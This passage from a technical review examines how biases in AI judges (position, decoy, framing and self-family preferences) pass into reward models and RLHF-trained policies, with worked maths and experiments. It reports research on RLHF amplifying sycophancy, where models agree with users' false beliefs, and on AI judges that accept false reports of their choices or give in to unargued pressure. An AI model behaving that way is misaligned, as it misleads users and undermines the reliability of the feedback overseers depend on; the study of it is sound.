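| 110 | 87.2% | 75.7% |

The smallest models strongly favoured the second answer, while the largest favoured the first. This loosely fits the theory that having more layers makes a model favour earlier text, since larger models usually have more layers. However, large and small models also differ in other ways.

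But the favoured slot can also change within a single model. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first slot on reading passages and the second on essays. Zhang and colleagues found 300 pairs of summaries on which GPT-4o-mini consistently preferred one slot, and it favoured the second in 273 of them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the same model leaned towards the first slot on a different set of questions. Each model's architecture stayed the same, so the task and the learned weights must help determine which slot benefits.

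Part of the effect also comes from specific attention heads, the units that determine which earlier words a model draws on. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examined 41 judges and switched off a few of these heads. Removing the heads most involved in position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others. Heads in an untrained network have random weights, so this concentration is probably a product of training.

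Some order effects remain unexplained. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared a machine-learning experiment with a version containing a planted flaw. When a judge was right in only one order, the sound experiment often came first in that order. In 92% of such correct verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6, its reasons identified the flaw, so it could find the problem but missed the right answer when the order changed. The researchers suspect that reading the flawed version first distorts how the judge reads the sound one.

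### Which source fits each effect

The evidence suggests that response order affects AI judges because of their architecture, while training and the task determine which position they favour. Human labels are unlikely to be the main cause, because Nvidia's human annotators slightly favoured the second response, whereas many AI judges favour the first. The missing experiment would measure one model's position preference after pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. In the last stage, it would train one copy of the model on labels that favour one position and another on the same labels with that preference removed.

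It is still unclear what causes the attraction effect. Tuning often makes it more visible, but there is no good evidence that human preference labels cause it. The case of the nurses shows that ranking options attribute by attribute can produce the effect without any human example. The cross-tuning study did not include the effect among its 32 biases, but repeating the study with decoys would separate the base model's contribution from that of the tuning data. Pretraining two small models, one without any text about decoys, would test whether models copy the effect from text. However, small models may be too weak to choose sensibly between two phones, which was already a problem with DaVinci.

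The simplest explanation for similarity effects is that a judge's impressions of two similar answers rise and fall together. This would apply to people and models alike, so the resemblance between people and related models doesn't require inheritance. A first step in testing for inheritance would be to compare judges on the same near-copies before and after tuning. Existing results on the compromise effect point in opposite directions, so researchers first need to establish that models have it.

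Framing has the best evidence of any effect for an origin in pretraining, but the scores of the fully tuned models weaken that evidence. Human writing is a plausible source, because people often use negative wording when they already think something is bad, and a model that predicts text would learn the association. To test this, researchers would have to pretrain two models with the same architecture, one on texts with that association and one on texts without it, then tune both on identical data.

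## What theory says happens to a biased label in training

A reward model trained on an AI judge's labels scores each answer alone. It receives the answer's text, but not the answer's position in the judge's prompt or the other answers there. The effect of a distorted label on training therefore depends on whether the distortion correlates with anything in the text.

A slot effect doesn't, provided the slots are random. Long and short answers, good and bad ones, all benefit from the favoured slot equally often. The reward model has nothing to attribute the extra votes to, so they only weaken the signal. A judge that favours an assertive tone is different, because the extra votes always go to the same kind of text. The reward model learns them as a reward for sounding assertive, and the policy learns to sound assertive. (A policy can learn a tone, but it can't learn to write an answer that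 comes first.)

### What a slot effect costs

In the earlier example with a quality gap of 0.4 and a slot effect of 1.0, the better answer wins about 58% of the time in random order, compared with 60% without the slot effect. The reward model then fits a gap of 0.32 instead of 0.40. The better answer still gets the higher score, but the developer needs about 60% more labels to measure the gap as reliably. With a slot effect of 3.0, the fitted gap falls to 0.07 and the developer needs roughly 30 times as many labels as with no slot effect.

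The shrinkage is also uneven. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL* that labels averaged over both orders generally no longer fit a Bradley–Terry model, even if the judge's underlying preferences do. Suppose A is better than B by 2, B is better than C by 2, and the slot effect is 3. The averaged labels imply a gap of 0.54 between A and B, 0.54 between B and C, and 1.86 between A and C. No set of scores can fit all three gaps, because the first two add up to only 1.08.

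Cai and colleagues avoid this by giving the slot effect its own term in the model. The developer can estimate that term from pairs shown in both orders, and sometimes from pairs shown in only one. Suppose the earlier letter always comes first, and the log-odds in its favour are 1.4 for A over B, 1.6 for B over C and 2.0 for A over C. Each figure is a quality gap plus the slot effect. The gaps between A and B and between B and C add up to the gap between A and C, so adding the first two figures and subtracting the third leaves the slot effect, 1.4 + 1.6 − 2.0 = 1.0.

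A harmless slot effect becomes harmful if a developer always compares a new model's answer with an old model's and always puts the new one first. The effect is then indistinguishable from the new model's quality, so the reward model will attribute it to whatever marks the new model's answers, such as their length or headings.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove preferences that depend on the text itself. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers from all four, in both orders. The verdict reversed on 55% of pairs when the order was swapped. After averaging over both orders, every judge still gave answers from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges gave them. Counting reversals as ties hid some of this preference, which averaged 6.7 points over all pairs and 21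 points on pairs with consistent verdicts, though the consistent pairs are a selected group and may not be typical.

### How optimisation enlarges a preference for a feature

Reinforcement learning usually aims for a high average reward while keeping the policy close to a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times a measure of the distance between the two policies (the KL divergence). The policy that does best under this rule is

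policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty, which lets the policy move further towards high rewards.

Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's answers have some feature, such as an assertive tone, and that the reward model gives them a spurious bonus of 0.2. This is a small bias. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a judge that picks the assertive version of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. If the answers are equally good apart from the tone, training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(0.2/β). At β = 0.1, this gives

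0.25 × exp(2) = 0.25 × 7.39 = 1.85,

so the feature now appears in 65% of answers.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Answers with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 1 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 93% |

The bias can matter even if the feature doesn't become more common. If assertive answers are truly worse by 0.2, training on correct labels would cut their share from 20% to about 3% at β = 0.1. The spurious bonus cancels this and leaves the share at 20%, so a developer who checked only for growth would miss the bias.

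Picking the best of several answers can amplify a bias even more, because it uses only their ranking. If four answers are equal except for the feature, even a tiny bonus for the feature decides the winner. The winner then has the feature whenever at least one of the four does. If each answer has a 20% chance of having it, that happens 59% of the time with four answers and 97% of the time with 16. Real answers also differ in quality, which makes a small bonus less decisive.

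### The condition for amplification

The worked example gave every answer with the feature the same bonus. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.) Let g be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the feature's share = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

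with the covariance taken over the reference policy's answers. The feature becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. If p is its original share, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over answers with and without it, this becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

In the worked example, p(1 − p) is 0.16, m₁ − m₀ is 6.39 and Z is 2.28, so the share rises by 45 points, from 20% to 65%. When the reference policy almost always or almost never produces the feature, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so training changes the share little unless the reward gap is very large.

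When the optimisation is weak, a feature becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. When the optimisation is strong, the average can predict the wrong direction, because exp(r/β) gives much more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose that 20% of answers have the feature. Of these, 90% have a reward of −0.1 and 10% have +0.4, for an average of −0.05, while all answers without the feature have a reward of 0. At β = 1, the feature's share falls to 19%. At β = 0.1, it rises to 59%, because the policy concentrates on the few answers that have both the feature and a high reward.

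*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the same idea to each training step. The change in a trait over a step equals the trait's covariance with the factor by which the step multiplies each answer's probability. A trait can therefore spread even if the judge doesn't reward the trait itself, as long as it tends to occur in answers that the judge rewards for something else.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the labels. A reward gap between answers with the feature and answers without it can come only from pairs that contain one of each. If the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model, answers with the feature have the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds in their favour on these mixed pairs are positive. They can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. For example, if they win 60% of the time on nine pairs and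 1% of the time on a tenth, they win 54% overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09.

The theory assumes unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the best possible policy. Context effects depart from the Bradley–Terry model. When labels don't fit that model, the result is weaker, and the theory guarantees a reward gap only if the average log-odds exceed a margin that grows with the reward model's error.

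To check how often such gaps occur, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average reward. As predicted, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This supports the mechanism for one feature of the text, agreement with the user. It isn't evidence that AI judges share the bias. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from models or explicit rules could avoid some human biases, but an AI judge would only help if it didn't have the same preference.

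### How queries with three answers can reverse the reward

A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from a judge that makes no mistakes. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens when the model assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as the usual reward model does. Under IIA, the relative odds of choosing between two options don't depend on which other options are available. This assumption fails when two options are near-copies, like Debreu's two Beethoven recordings.

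Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. Each query shows two answers of the popular kind, y₁ and y₂, and one of the unpopular kind, y₃. People who like the popular kind are indifferent between its two versions, so the votes split 30%, 30% and 40%. The usual training method looks for rewards that reproduce these shares:

r(y₃) − r(y₁) = log(0.4/0.3) = +0.29.

The unpopular answer gets the higher reward. If the query had shown only y₁ and y₃, the votes would have been 60 to 40 and the result would have been correct:

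r(y₃) − r(y₁) = log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41.

The policy makes the difference much larger. If the reference policy gives the unpopular kind 20% of the time and β is 0.1, the first reward raises its share to 82%, while the second cuts it to less than 1%.

In this two-type setting, the reward model effectively compares each type's share of the votes with its share of the answers shown. Suppose a policy writes the popular type 80% of the time and each query shows four of its answers. In queries that contain both types, the popular type makes up 66% of the answers on average but gets only 60% of the votes, so the reward model scores it lower. A policy that already writes mostly what people want can therefore produce data that trains it to write the less popular type. This can't happen with two answers per query, because each type makes up exactly half of every mixed pair.

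Xu and colleagues tested this with one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators and was instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one otherwise. It picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of queries, whether there were two answers or four. A reward model trained on the pairs predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time. When each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, the reward model's accuracy fell below 50% and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher. As before, three answers sharing 70% of the votes get about 23% each, less than the 30% for the short answer.

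This example uses a single question and simulated annotators, so it shows that the failure can happen in a real reward model, but not how common it is. The failure also depends on the judge treating similar answers as near-substitutes. In the experiments with related models' answers, judges showed little or no vote-splitting within a prompt beyond what Luce's rule predicts, so the harm there should be much smaller than in this example.

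Xu and colleagues suggest splitting a larger query into several pairwise choices, although they warn that this could have other flaws. If the developer knows only the winner of each query and records it as beating each of the others, y₃ beats y₁ in 40 queries out of 100 and loses to it in 30, so the wrong answer still comes out ahead. Asking for a full ranking, or judging each pair separately, recovers the 60–40 preference.

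Even when pairwise labels are honest, the final ranking of two options can depend on which other options are compared. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats red by 3 to 2, so blue gets the higher reward when only these two colours are compared. Adding green to the comparisons gives red 7 wins in total, blue 6 and green 2, and the standard reward model then favours red, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The same could happen with a single AI judge that applies different criteria on different occasions.

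The proposed remedy is to train for a policy that no other policy beats on average in direct comparisons. In this example, that policy chooses blue whether or not green is present. This corrects how training combines the verdicts, but the policy will still favour any feature that the verdicts favour.

### Where attraction and compromise could enter

A pairwise label can't contain an attraction or compromise effect caused by a third answer, because the judge sees only two. These effects can enter training only if the prompt contains something else to compare the answers with, such as more answers to rank, a reference answer, or scored examples.

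In a ranking, the result depends on which answers appear beside decoys. If every kind of answer is equally likely to appear beside a slightly worse version of itself, the attraction effect averages out, as a slot effect does. But a policy that often writes in one style will produce many sets that contain both a good and a poor answer in that style. If the poor answer acts as a decoy for the good one, the common style gains an unearned advantage.

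In the earlier illustration, a decoy raised a target from 50% to 58% of the votes and left its competitor with 40%. If a decoy like that accompanied the common style in half of the sets and never accompanied the rival style, the pooled votes would imply a reward gap of about 0.18 between the two styles, close to the 0.2 in the worked example. This is only a hypothesis about training, since researchers have measured decoy effects mostly with numerical options. Vote-splitting has the opposite effect, because answers in a common style compete with each other for votes.

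A compromise effect, in which the judge favours the middle option, might make answers more moderate. Which answer is in the middle depends on the others, but some answers land there more often. If three answers are sampled at random from the same policy, an answer of median length has a 50% chance of falling between the other two in length, while one at the 10th percentile has only an 18% chance. The judge would therefore reward moderate length on average, and perhaps moderate tone or claims too. Since the policy's own answers define the middle, training would mainly reduce their variety.

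This drift towards middling answers is also a hypothesis, and it has a weaker basis because there is contradictory evidence on whether language models show a compromise effect at all. If the effect is reversed, as it was in the digital twins, the same reasoning predicts a drift towards extremes.

Reference answers and examples often stay the same throughout training. If an example makes the judge score every answer to a question 0.7 points lower, the policy doesn't change, because an equal change to every reward cancels out in the formula. A fixed context does harm when it affects some answers more than others. For example, a reference answer could act as a decoy, raising the score of any answer that is slightly better than it in every respect, and the training procedure would not average out this bias.

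### One judge compared with many raters

Human labels usually come from many people, whose quirks partly cancel out. Suppose raters' preferences for some feature vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. The average preference of 50 raters who each label the same number of pairs would typically be about 0.07 away from zero. A single AI judge whose preference is one standard deviation from zero would be off by 0.5 on every label. In the worked example with β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.07 raises the feature from 20% to 34% of answers, and a bonus of 0.5 raises it to 97%.

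So an AI judge could do more damage than human raters even if its biases were no larger than a typical person's. But this only applies to biases that differ between people. If nearly everyone prefers answers that agree with them, hiring more raters won't reduce that bias.

Developers can use a panel of AI judges instead of one. How much this helps depends on ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. Averaging n judges whose errors have equal variance and correlation ρ reduces the variance as much as averaging

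n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. If ρ is 0, this is n. If ρ is 1, it is 1. However many judges the developer adds, it can't exceed 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested several panels that chose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked labels for products in online shops.

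| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| The same study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same study, frontier and open models mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's majority and that figure. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

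The three frontier judges in the table were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they tended to make errors on the same pairs. Although they came from three companies, errors were about as strongly correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, which is why mixing them gave the most effective votes. But more effective votes don't guarantee a better panel. The majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. On a set of safety comparisons where all the judges did worse, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

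Kohli also reports that people's judgments on the same kind of task amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This fits the idea that people's errors are more independent than the models' errors. But the comparison makes people look more independent than they are, because the majority of 100 annotators defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most people shared didn't count as one.

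These figures cover all kinds of errors, so they don't show how far judges share context effects in particular. Some context effects are clearly shared. Six judges from several companies all favoured answers with a recent date, and averaging their verdicts would keep that preference. Preferences that differ between judges are easier to dilute. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, 18.5% of outcomes changed when a panel shared a model family with one of the candidates, compared with a balanced panel, so a developer can reduce that distortion by choosing judges from different families.

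### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

If averaging more judges doesn't remove a shared bias, the developer needs some labels that don't have it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a small set of pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. The difference between the two sets of labels provides an estimate of the bias, which the method subtracts:

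corrected value = AI value on the large set − (AI value − human value) on the small set.

Suppose the judge prefers the assertive answer in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 pairs labelled by both the judge and people, the judge prefers the assertive answer 61% of the time and people prefer it 52% of the time. Subtracting this 9-point difference from 60% gives a corrected figure of 51%. Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the quantity that training optimises, so the policy learns from the corrected signal.

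The correction helps more when the judge and people disagree less often. In this example, the 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the judge disagrees with people on 15% of pairs, the correction lowers this to about 1.8. If it disagrees on 25%, the correction gives no improvement, because the noise in the estimated bias cancels the benefit of the large set. Keeping disagreement below 25% is hard, since GPT-4o mini agreed with people on only 67% of ordinary MT-Bench answers. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels can make the estimate less noisy.

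The small set also has to cover the kinds of answer in the large one. If the answers in the two sets come from different models, the method gives more weight to human-labelled pairs of answers that the model being trained would be likely to write. This can't work if people labelled no such pairs.

In an experiment on writing positive film reviews, a policy trained with Xia and colleagues' correction beat the starting model on 93% of prompts, compared with 84% without the correction and 96% with clean labels. However, the researchers created the "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the original labels at random. Random flips don't favour any feature, so they weaken the signal as a slot effect does. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well the method removes a systematic preference.

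Cai and colleagues need fewer human labels because they make stronger assumptions. They first remove each judge's slot effect, then look for the preferences the judges share and the main ways in which they differ. They use the human labels only to determine how to combine these. A developer has to estimate 49 independent scores to rank 50 items from human comparisons alone, but only one number to rescale the judges' consensus.

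Combining judges assumes that some mix of their preferences matches what people want. If all the judges reward citations equally, rescaling their consensus won't remove that preference. If people value something that no judge responds to, no combination will add it. A developer with few human labels can still do better by using the judges, because an estimate from those labels alone would be very noisy. With more labels, the mismatch eventually causes more error than the noise would, so Cai and colleagues' method adjusts how much it relies on the judges.

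A correction can also stop working when the comparisons change. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, study the case where developers choose the most informative pairs to label. A judge might overrate long answers about coding and underrate long answers about writing by the same amount. The errors cancel on an even mixture of the two topics, so the judge looks unbiased. If the developer then selects mostly coding questions, the reward model learns to favour length.

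Du and colleagues jointly estimate the human reward and the judge's deviation from it, and choose comparisons that help distinguish the two. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, this reduced the estimated loss from an imperfect policy by 29% compared with a similar method that ignored the deviation when choosing comparisons. Even without deliberate selection, the policy's answers change as it learns, so human labels from the start of training may no longer describe the judge's errors at the end.

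When the developer knows which feature is the problem, a penalty is simpler. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops a feature from becoming more common than in the reference policy, which is β × log(m₁/m₀). In the worked example this is 0.2, the same as the spurious bonus. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect the feature, and it only prevents an increase. If assertive answers are truly 0.2 worse and the bonus offsets this, the penalty is zero and their share stays at 20% instead of falling to 3%.

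All methods that use human labels treat them as the standard, so they correct an AI judge towards people's choices, including any context effects in them. If people rank answers in sets that contain decoys, a perfect correction would give the judge the human attraction effect. To avoid this, the developer has to show people the answers in random order and, where possible, in pairs.

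## Training experiments with distorted feedback

In theory, if responses are shown in random order, a judge that favours one position only weakens the reward signal, while a judge that favours a certain kind of text teaches the policy to write it. Training experiments have tested the first prediction much more than the second. Most of them compare complete systems that differ in several ways, so it is often hard to tell how much any one distortion contributed to a result.

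### Averaging over both orders

All three of the PaLM 2 models that Lee and colleagues tried as labellers in 2023 had position effects, and the smallest model's was severe:

| Labeller | Same slot chosen in both orders | Slot favoured in those cases | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 18% | first (94%) | 78.0% |
| Small | 21% | second (91%) | 73.8% |
| Extra small | 56% | second (99%) | 62.7% |

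As described earlier, the researchers averaged the two orders, and the policy trained on the large labeller's labels did about as well as one trained on human labels. They also trained a policy on the extra-small model's labels. People preferred its summaries to the untreated baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large labeller's policy, a difference that could be due to chance. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and when the researchers adjusted for length, both beat the baseline 59% of the time.

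A developer can still train a useful policy with a judge that reverses more than half of its verdicts when the order changes, by averaging over both orders. The experiment can't show how much the averaging helped, because the researchers didn't train a policy on labels from a single order.

They did find that a small improvement in the labels can matter. A longer prompt that asked for reasoning raised the large labeller's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%. When people compared the two resulting policies directly, they preferred the one trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. Oddly, the preferred policy's reward model was less accurate, at 74.2% against 77.9% for the other. This may be chance, since only two policies were compared, but it is a reason to test the policy as well as the reward model.

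### Scoring each answer alone

A developer can avoid position effects between answers by having the judge score one answer at a time. When Lee and colleagues used the extra-small labeller this way during training, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the same labeller's pairwise labels 60% of the time (56% after adjusting for length). Part of the gain may have come from dropping the separate reward model, which goes out of date as the policy changes.

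In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared separate scoring of answers with direct comparison, using ten models. Separate scores agreed with human preferences more often for every model and dataset, but the size of the advantage varied greatly. GPT-4 agreed with people about which answer was safer 79% of the time with separate scores and 56% with direct comparisons, while for helpfulness the two figures were almost identical. The direct-comparison figures average the accuracy over the two answer orders, so they still include errors caused by position. Averaging the preferences over both orders before measuring accuracy might have narrowed the gap.

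The results for the trained policies are less clear. The choice of training algorithm evidently mattered more than the form of judging. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Depending on the algorithm, policies trained on pairwise preferences won 76% to 78% of the time, and those trained on separate scores won 66% to 98% of the time.

### Training the judge to ignore position

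Recent systems often train the judge as well as the policy. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to judge creative writing. It writes criteria for the task, criticises two texts and scores each from 0 to 10. The researchers first fine-tuned it on judgments by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which favoured the first text about 60% of the time. They kept only pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders, yet the new judge started out favouring the second text.

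Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for choosing the text that people had preferred. Every pair appeared in both orders, and the share of verdicts for the first slot moved towards 50%. The judge loses reward whenever its slot preference outweighs a real difference it has detected. On pairs it can't tell apart, the preference doesn't change its average reward, because always choosing the second text is right half the time, just like guessing.

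The share still fluctuated between batches of training examples, so Jia and colleagues gave more weight to correct verdicts for the slot the judge picked less often. If the judge picks the second text in 60 of 100 verdicts, a correct verdict for the first slot counts 60/50 = 1.2 times as much as usual, and one for the second slot counts 0.8 times as much. This made the share steadier. However, a share of 50% only shows that the judge favors neither slot overall, and the flip rate may still be high.

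The researchers then used the finished judge to train a policy. For each prompt, the policy generated a group of texts, and the judge compared each with a reference text chosen at random from the same group. This limits one possible context effect, since no fixed reference can act as a decoy throughout training. The researchers also discarded a prompt if nearly all the texts beat the reference or nearly all lost to it.

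On the developers' own writing test, this policy scored 3.84, and a policy trained with a conventional reward model, which scored each text alone, scored 2.83. The conventionally trained policy also added about seven times as much text explaining how well it had met the request. However, the conventional reward model was more accurate on both of the developers' sets of human preferences (65% against 57%, and 63% against 55%). The two policies were also trained with different algorithms, so removing the slot preference may have contributed little to the difference between them.

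*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a judge that writes a checklist for each question and then checks both answers against it. Its developers shuffled the order of the answers at random during training. To test for position effects, they measured its accuracy with the answers in each dataset's original order, then with every pair reversed. The two accuracies differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points across six test sets.

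One of the comparison judges, RRM-7B, was far less stable. On a set of questions with precise instructions, its accuracy was 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other, a difference of 46 points. Its average across the two orders was 53%, barely better than guessing.

Shuffling probably doesn't explain all of *Rubric-ARM*'s stability. An earlier checklist judge was trained only on example checklists and verdicts, and its results differed by just 2.5 points between orders. Perhaps checking specific requirements makes a judge's verdict depend less on position.

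To train a policy, the developers queried *Rubric-ARM* with the responses in both orders and averaged the verdicts. The policy's average score over several benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when another judge supplied the reward. But *Rubric-ARM* was also more accurate than that judge, so these scores don't show how much of the benefit came from stable verdicts and how much from more accurate ones.

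### When someone misreports a choice

A preference label is supposed to record an opinion the judge would stand by. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by telling people and AI judges that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a switch. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the switches.

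Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. On four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as the worker's choice, and the worker had to justify it. The workers missed 91% of these 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One worker chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

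The justifications suggest that some workers partly remembered their choice:

| What the justification described | Share of switches |
|---|---|
| The answer that the worker had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer on the page | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |
| The switch itself | 9.0% |

Language models sorted the justifications into these groups, with some manual checking. The page also showed only one answer, so the workers couldn't compare the two again.

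The 91% result suggests that many of the workers' choices were weakly held. In the same experiment, the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which also suggests this. The 91% is not an error rate for human labels, because a labelling platform normally records a choice when the worker clicks, and forgetting it later doesn't change the record.

Fifteen AI judges, all from older model generations, took a similar test on 200 pairs. Each chose an answer and gave its reasons. The next message calmly thanked it for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

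The judges could look back at their first reply, so correcting the mistake didn't require much self-knowledge. When that reply contained only a letter, with no reasons, four judges accepted the false report significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges rejected almost every false report in both versions, so they must have used the recorded letter or judged the answers again.

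Wu also tried pressure without a false report. The message correctly stated the judge's choice, then said the other answer was much better and the judge should reconsider. Among the 13 judges with usable data, the median judge gave in 91% of the time. An opinion like this contains some information, so changing a close verdict could be reasonable, but nearly always giving in to someone who offers no argument is hard to justify. As with earlier scores, it is safer to leave such opinions out of the prompt.

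### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu's last experiment measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu used a public set of 160,800 pairs of assistant answers labeled with human preferences. Wu swapped the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model several times each, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu tested the models on 8,552 other pairs whose labels were unchanged.

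The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which the model scored the preferred answer above the other one. Based on fitted curves, the smaller model's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped, and the larger model's halves when 32.6% are. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, changed far less.

A simple calculation shows why. If an answer truly wins with probability p and a share s of the labels are swapped, it wins in the labels with probability

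(1 − s)p + s(1 − p).

This stays above one half whenever p is above one half and s is below it. So with enough data, the reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, but the gap between their scores shrinks. The table shows this for an answer that truly wins 80% of the time, alongside the accuracy the smaller reward model lost in the experiment.

| Labels swapped | Wins in the labels | Fitted gap | Measured loss of accuracy |
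|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | none |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

The gap in this example halves at about 22%. In the idealised calculation the halving point can't be above 25%, so that calculation doesn't explain the larger model's 32.6%. Perhaps a single pass through the data left even the model trained on clean labels short of the best fit.

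A smaller gap matters because halving every reward has the same effect on the policy as doubling the penalty β. A developer who knew that the rewards had shrunk evenly could offset this by halving β.

As the rewards shrank, their correlation with answer length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information and the scores lay close together, but longer answers still tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). Random errors favour neither long nor short answers, so the reward model must have picked up this tendency elsewhere, perhaps from how the network processes text. When answers appear in random order, a slot effect might therefore do slightly more harm than the theory predicts, because such tendencies can have more influence when the labels carry a weaker signal.

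We can use these figures to estimate how many labels would have been wrong if Lee and colleagues had not averaged over both orders. The extra-small model picked the same slot in both orders on 56% of pairs. If each pair were shown in one random order, half of those labels would be wrong, or 28% of all labels. For the large model, the equivalent figure is 9%. Wu's smaller reward model lost half its margin at a level well below 28% but above 9%.

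### Errors on close pairs

Position effects mostly change verdicts on close pairs, so it matters which pairs have the wrong labels. Wu also swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Swapping labels on the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of reward model, while swapping them on the clear pairs left most of it intact. When the close pairs had swapped labels, the smaller model disagreed with the version trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the clear pairs did. The 40% is almost as high as the 44% disagreement from swapping half of all labels at random.

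Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. During training, each label pushes the two scores apart by an amount proportional to 1 minus the probability that the model already gives to that label. If that probability is 95%, the push is 0.05, and if it is 50%, the push is 0.5. But if the label on a clear pair is wrong, the model may give it a probability of only 5%, which makes the push 0.95 in the wrong direction. Wrong labels on clear pairs should therefore do a lot of damage too, so the explanation seems incomplete.

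The experiment probably overstates the harm from a position effect. It reversed every label in the close group, which taught the model the opposite of what people preferred. If the order were random, a position effect would reverse only about half of those labels. The close pairs would teach the model very little, which is less harmful than teaching it something false.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

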